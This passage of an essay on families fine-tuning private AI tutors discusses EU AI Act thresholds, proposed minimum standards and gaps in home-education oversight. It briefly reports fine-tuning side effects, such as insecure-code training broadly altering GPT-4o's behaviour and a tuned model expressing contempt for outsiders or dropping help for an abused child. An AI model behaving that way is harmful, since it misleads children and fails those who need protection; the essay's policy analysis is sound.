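Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who significantly modifies another organisation's model becomes a provider too. The Commission's rough test for a significant modification is whether it used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the AI Act's most capable class.

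A hypothetical family trains a model with 9 billion parameters on 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about as much text as 75 novels. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so one pass through this text needs about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The lower fixed threshold is about 60,000 times higher. A home graphics card that performs 50 trillion calculations a second would finish the family's training in three hours but would take 21 years to reach the threshold.

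The threshold is a sensible way to identify companies that rebuild a model on a large scale, but it is poor at detecting changes in values, which need very little computing power. The training on insecure code that changed GPT-4o's behaviour so broadly would have fallen far below the threshold.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to a parent, even one with a much bigger computer. They apply when someone places a model on the European market, which the Act ties to commercial activity. The Act also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it gives to other users. A mother who sold her AI tutor to other families would lose that exemption and might have duties as a supplier, such as making clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system. It is less certain how the Act would treat a hobbyist who gives a model away online.

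Owners of private models are still subject to ordinary law, so someone who uses one to defraud or harass people is as liable as if he had written the messages himself. Much like New Hampshire's homeschoolers, owners don't have to report anything or pass a test.

### Should every model meet a common minimum?

Those who want a minimum standard can point out that fine-tuning a model to share one value can change others in ways the owner didn't ask for, and that the people harmed may be the owner's children or strangers who never agreed to it. The outermost of Kirk and colleagues' tiers would set limits that apply whatever a user wants. A short list of limits, such as refusing to help someone abuse a child or build a weapon, would leave room for almost every religion and political party.

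Kunzman's conditions for enforcing a child's educational rights help show how far such a list could go. Protecting children from abuse is a vital interest, and people largely agree on what a model should refuse to do. But the state also needs the capacity to check and to act, which it has over a company and mostly lacks over a model stored on someone's computer. A rule that every model must treat all ways of life sympathetically would fail even before that point, because people don't agree on what would satisfy it. The defensible minimum therefore seems to be a narrow one that binds developers before release. It would protect the large majority of people, who never retrain a model, but would do little to stop an owner determined to get round it.

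Critics fear that officials would not keep the list short. *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, a July 2025 article in the conservative magazine The American Mind, warns that government will force the AI models used in schools into ideological uniformity. It argues that although teachers have biases, there are millions of them and each can resist an instruction, so a handful of models would be much easier to control. The article blames the political left in particular, but any party that won an election could use the same power. The history of the common school gives parents reason to take this concern seriously.

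The same article nevertheless recommends asking every widely used educational model a standard set of questions once a year, including how many genders there are, and publishing the answers so that schools and parents can choose among models. Unlike a pass mark, this doesn't require an official to decide which answers are right. Under the proposal, a think tank or watchdog could also run the tests instead of the government, which would make the state's opinion matter even less.

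In *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (2025), Eli Lehrer, who runs the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to a single standard. Lehrer draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine goods can conflict and that no formula ranks them for everybody. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found tensions between values in a quarter of the requests for personal advice among the 10,000 opening requests they examined from real chatbot conversations. A model that always resolved these tensions in the same way would constantly favour some values over others. This is a good argument against one complete morality for all models, but not against a few prohibitions on which Berlin's rival moralities would mostly agree.

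Some religious objections are to being made to use an AI system at all. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), Emory University legal scholars Mei and Broyde extend court rulings on religious parents and schools to AI that the state uses. They argue that people should be able to refuse systems that present dominant moral assumptions as neutral, and that a credible threat to conscience is enough without proof of harm. Their argument would help a parent who did not want a public school's AI tutor to teach her son. It applies much less to what she may install at home, where the state is not using the model.

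Another answer is to prepare society for bad models instead of trying to control every copy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this kind of resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), partly because restrictions on who can have powerful models are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. Families already do some of this work. In *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Muslim families in Bangladesh, some younger members checked suspicious material for older relatives who knew less about what AI can fake.

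The resilience argument applies well to an adult who owns his model. The man with the partisan model has colleagues who argue with him and other chatbots on his phone. The argument applies less well to a child whose parents chose her model and also decide whom she meets, because the people who would help her check its answers are the people who tuned it.

### A parent who teaches with the family's own model

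Some parents have already taken steps toward private AI models. In the Washington Examiner's *What are parents supposed to do about AI?*, a homeschooling parent describes using ordinary ChatGPT to plan schedules and check Latin declensions and fifth-grade mathematics. A mother in the Bangladeshi study allowed AI but restricted how it could interact with her children. *Why We're Surrounding Our Kids with AI* describes parents who go further and are developing AI friends, teachers and tutors for their four children. They report that even other homeschoolers, who tend to distrust screens, are astonished.

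Suppose the twelve-year-old's devout parents do the same. They download a small open-weight model, train it on sermons, catechisms and their favourite school books, and instruct it to treat their faith as true. It runs on a computer in the dining room and teaches her for three hours a day.

Her education may well improve. An AI tutor that can patiently explain chemistry at least weakens Curren and Blokhuis's objection that parents can't teach every subject as well as a school. The tutor also leaves her mother more time for what a parent does best.

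But the model makes it much easier to keep other views out. Before, her parents had to find suitable books one at a time, and a novel or an encyclopedia from the library might contain something they had not expected. The model can write as many stories as she likes, all consistent with her parents' views. When she asks why other people believe differently, she immediately gets a fluent answer that always explains their belief as an error.

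The parents may also have taught the model things they never intended. They can read a whole textbook before giving it to her, but nobody can read every answer a model might give. Given the side effects that Hunter and colleagues found, the model could express a contempt for outsiders that her parents don't share. It may also fail to reflect their views if they hold an unusual mix of political positions. Bućan and colleagues found that models tended to combine positions in the usual ways, even when instructed not to. If her parents are traditional about religion but want the state to redistribute wealth, instructions alone might leave the model conservative about both, or progressive about both.

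Her parents' access to her questions creates another problem. One night she asks the model whether a good Hindu can be saved. If she had asked a visiting aunt, the question would probably have gone no further, but the computer keeps a record that her parents can read in the morning. The American Mind argues that parents should be able to obtain their children's conversations with school AI systems, with good reason, since a parent needs to know if a chatbot is giving a child dangerous advice. But a girl who knows that her parents read everything may stop asking, and Reich's case for minimalist autonomy depends on her being able to question what she has been taught.

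An official who examined a girl's AI tutor would end up judging her parents' creed, and the parents could change the tutor's instructions as soon as he left. He would do better to follow Kunzman and test the girl's reading and arithmetic. He could also ask her a few questions about what her neighbours believe, which would reveal a tutor that misinforms her, whichever instructions it had been using.

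The outside class is also more valuable now. There she would meet classmates who disagree with her, and she could take her question about Hindus to someone who doesn't report to her parents. A model tuned to the family can only describe such people to her.

Existing rules on home education were not written with private AI tutors in mind. England's new register will record how many hours a child learns from her parents and how many from other people. Three hours a day with the family's own model seem to fit neither category, and there is no outside company from which the council could demand information. This gap matters most if something is wrong at home. A teacher would have to report signs of abuse, and a company that runs a chatbot can at least train it to tell a frightened child where to find help. The family's own model does not report to anyone, and whether it would tell her whom to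 call depends on whether her parents' training has preserved that behavior.
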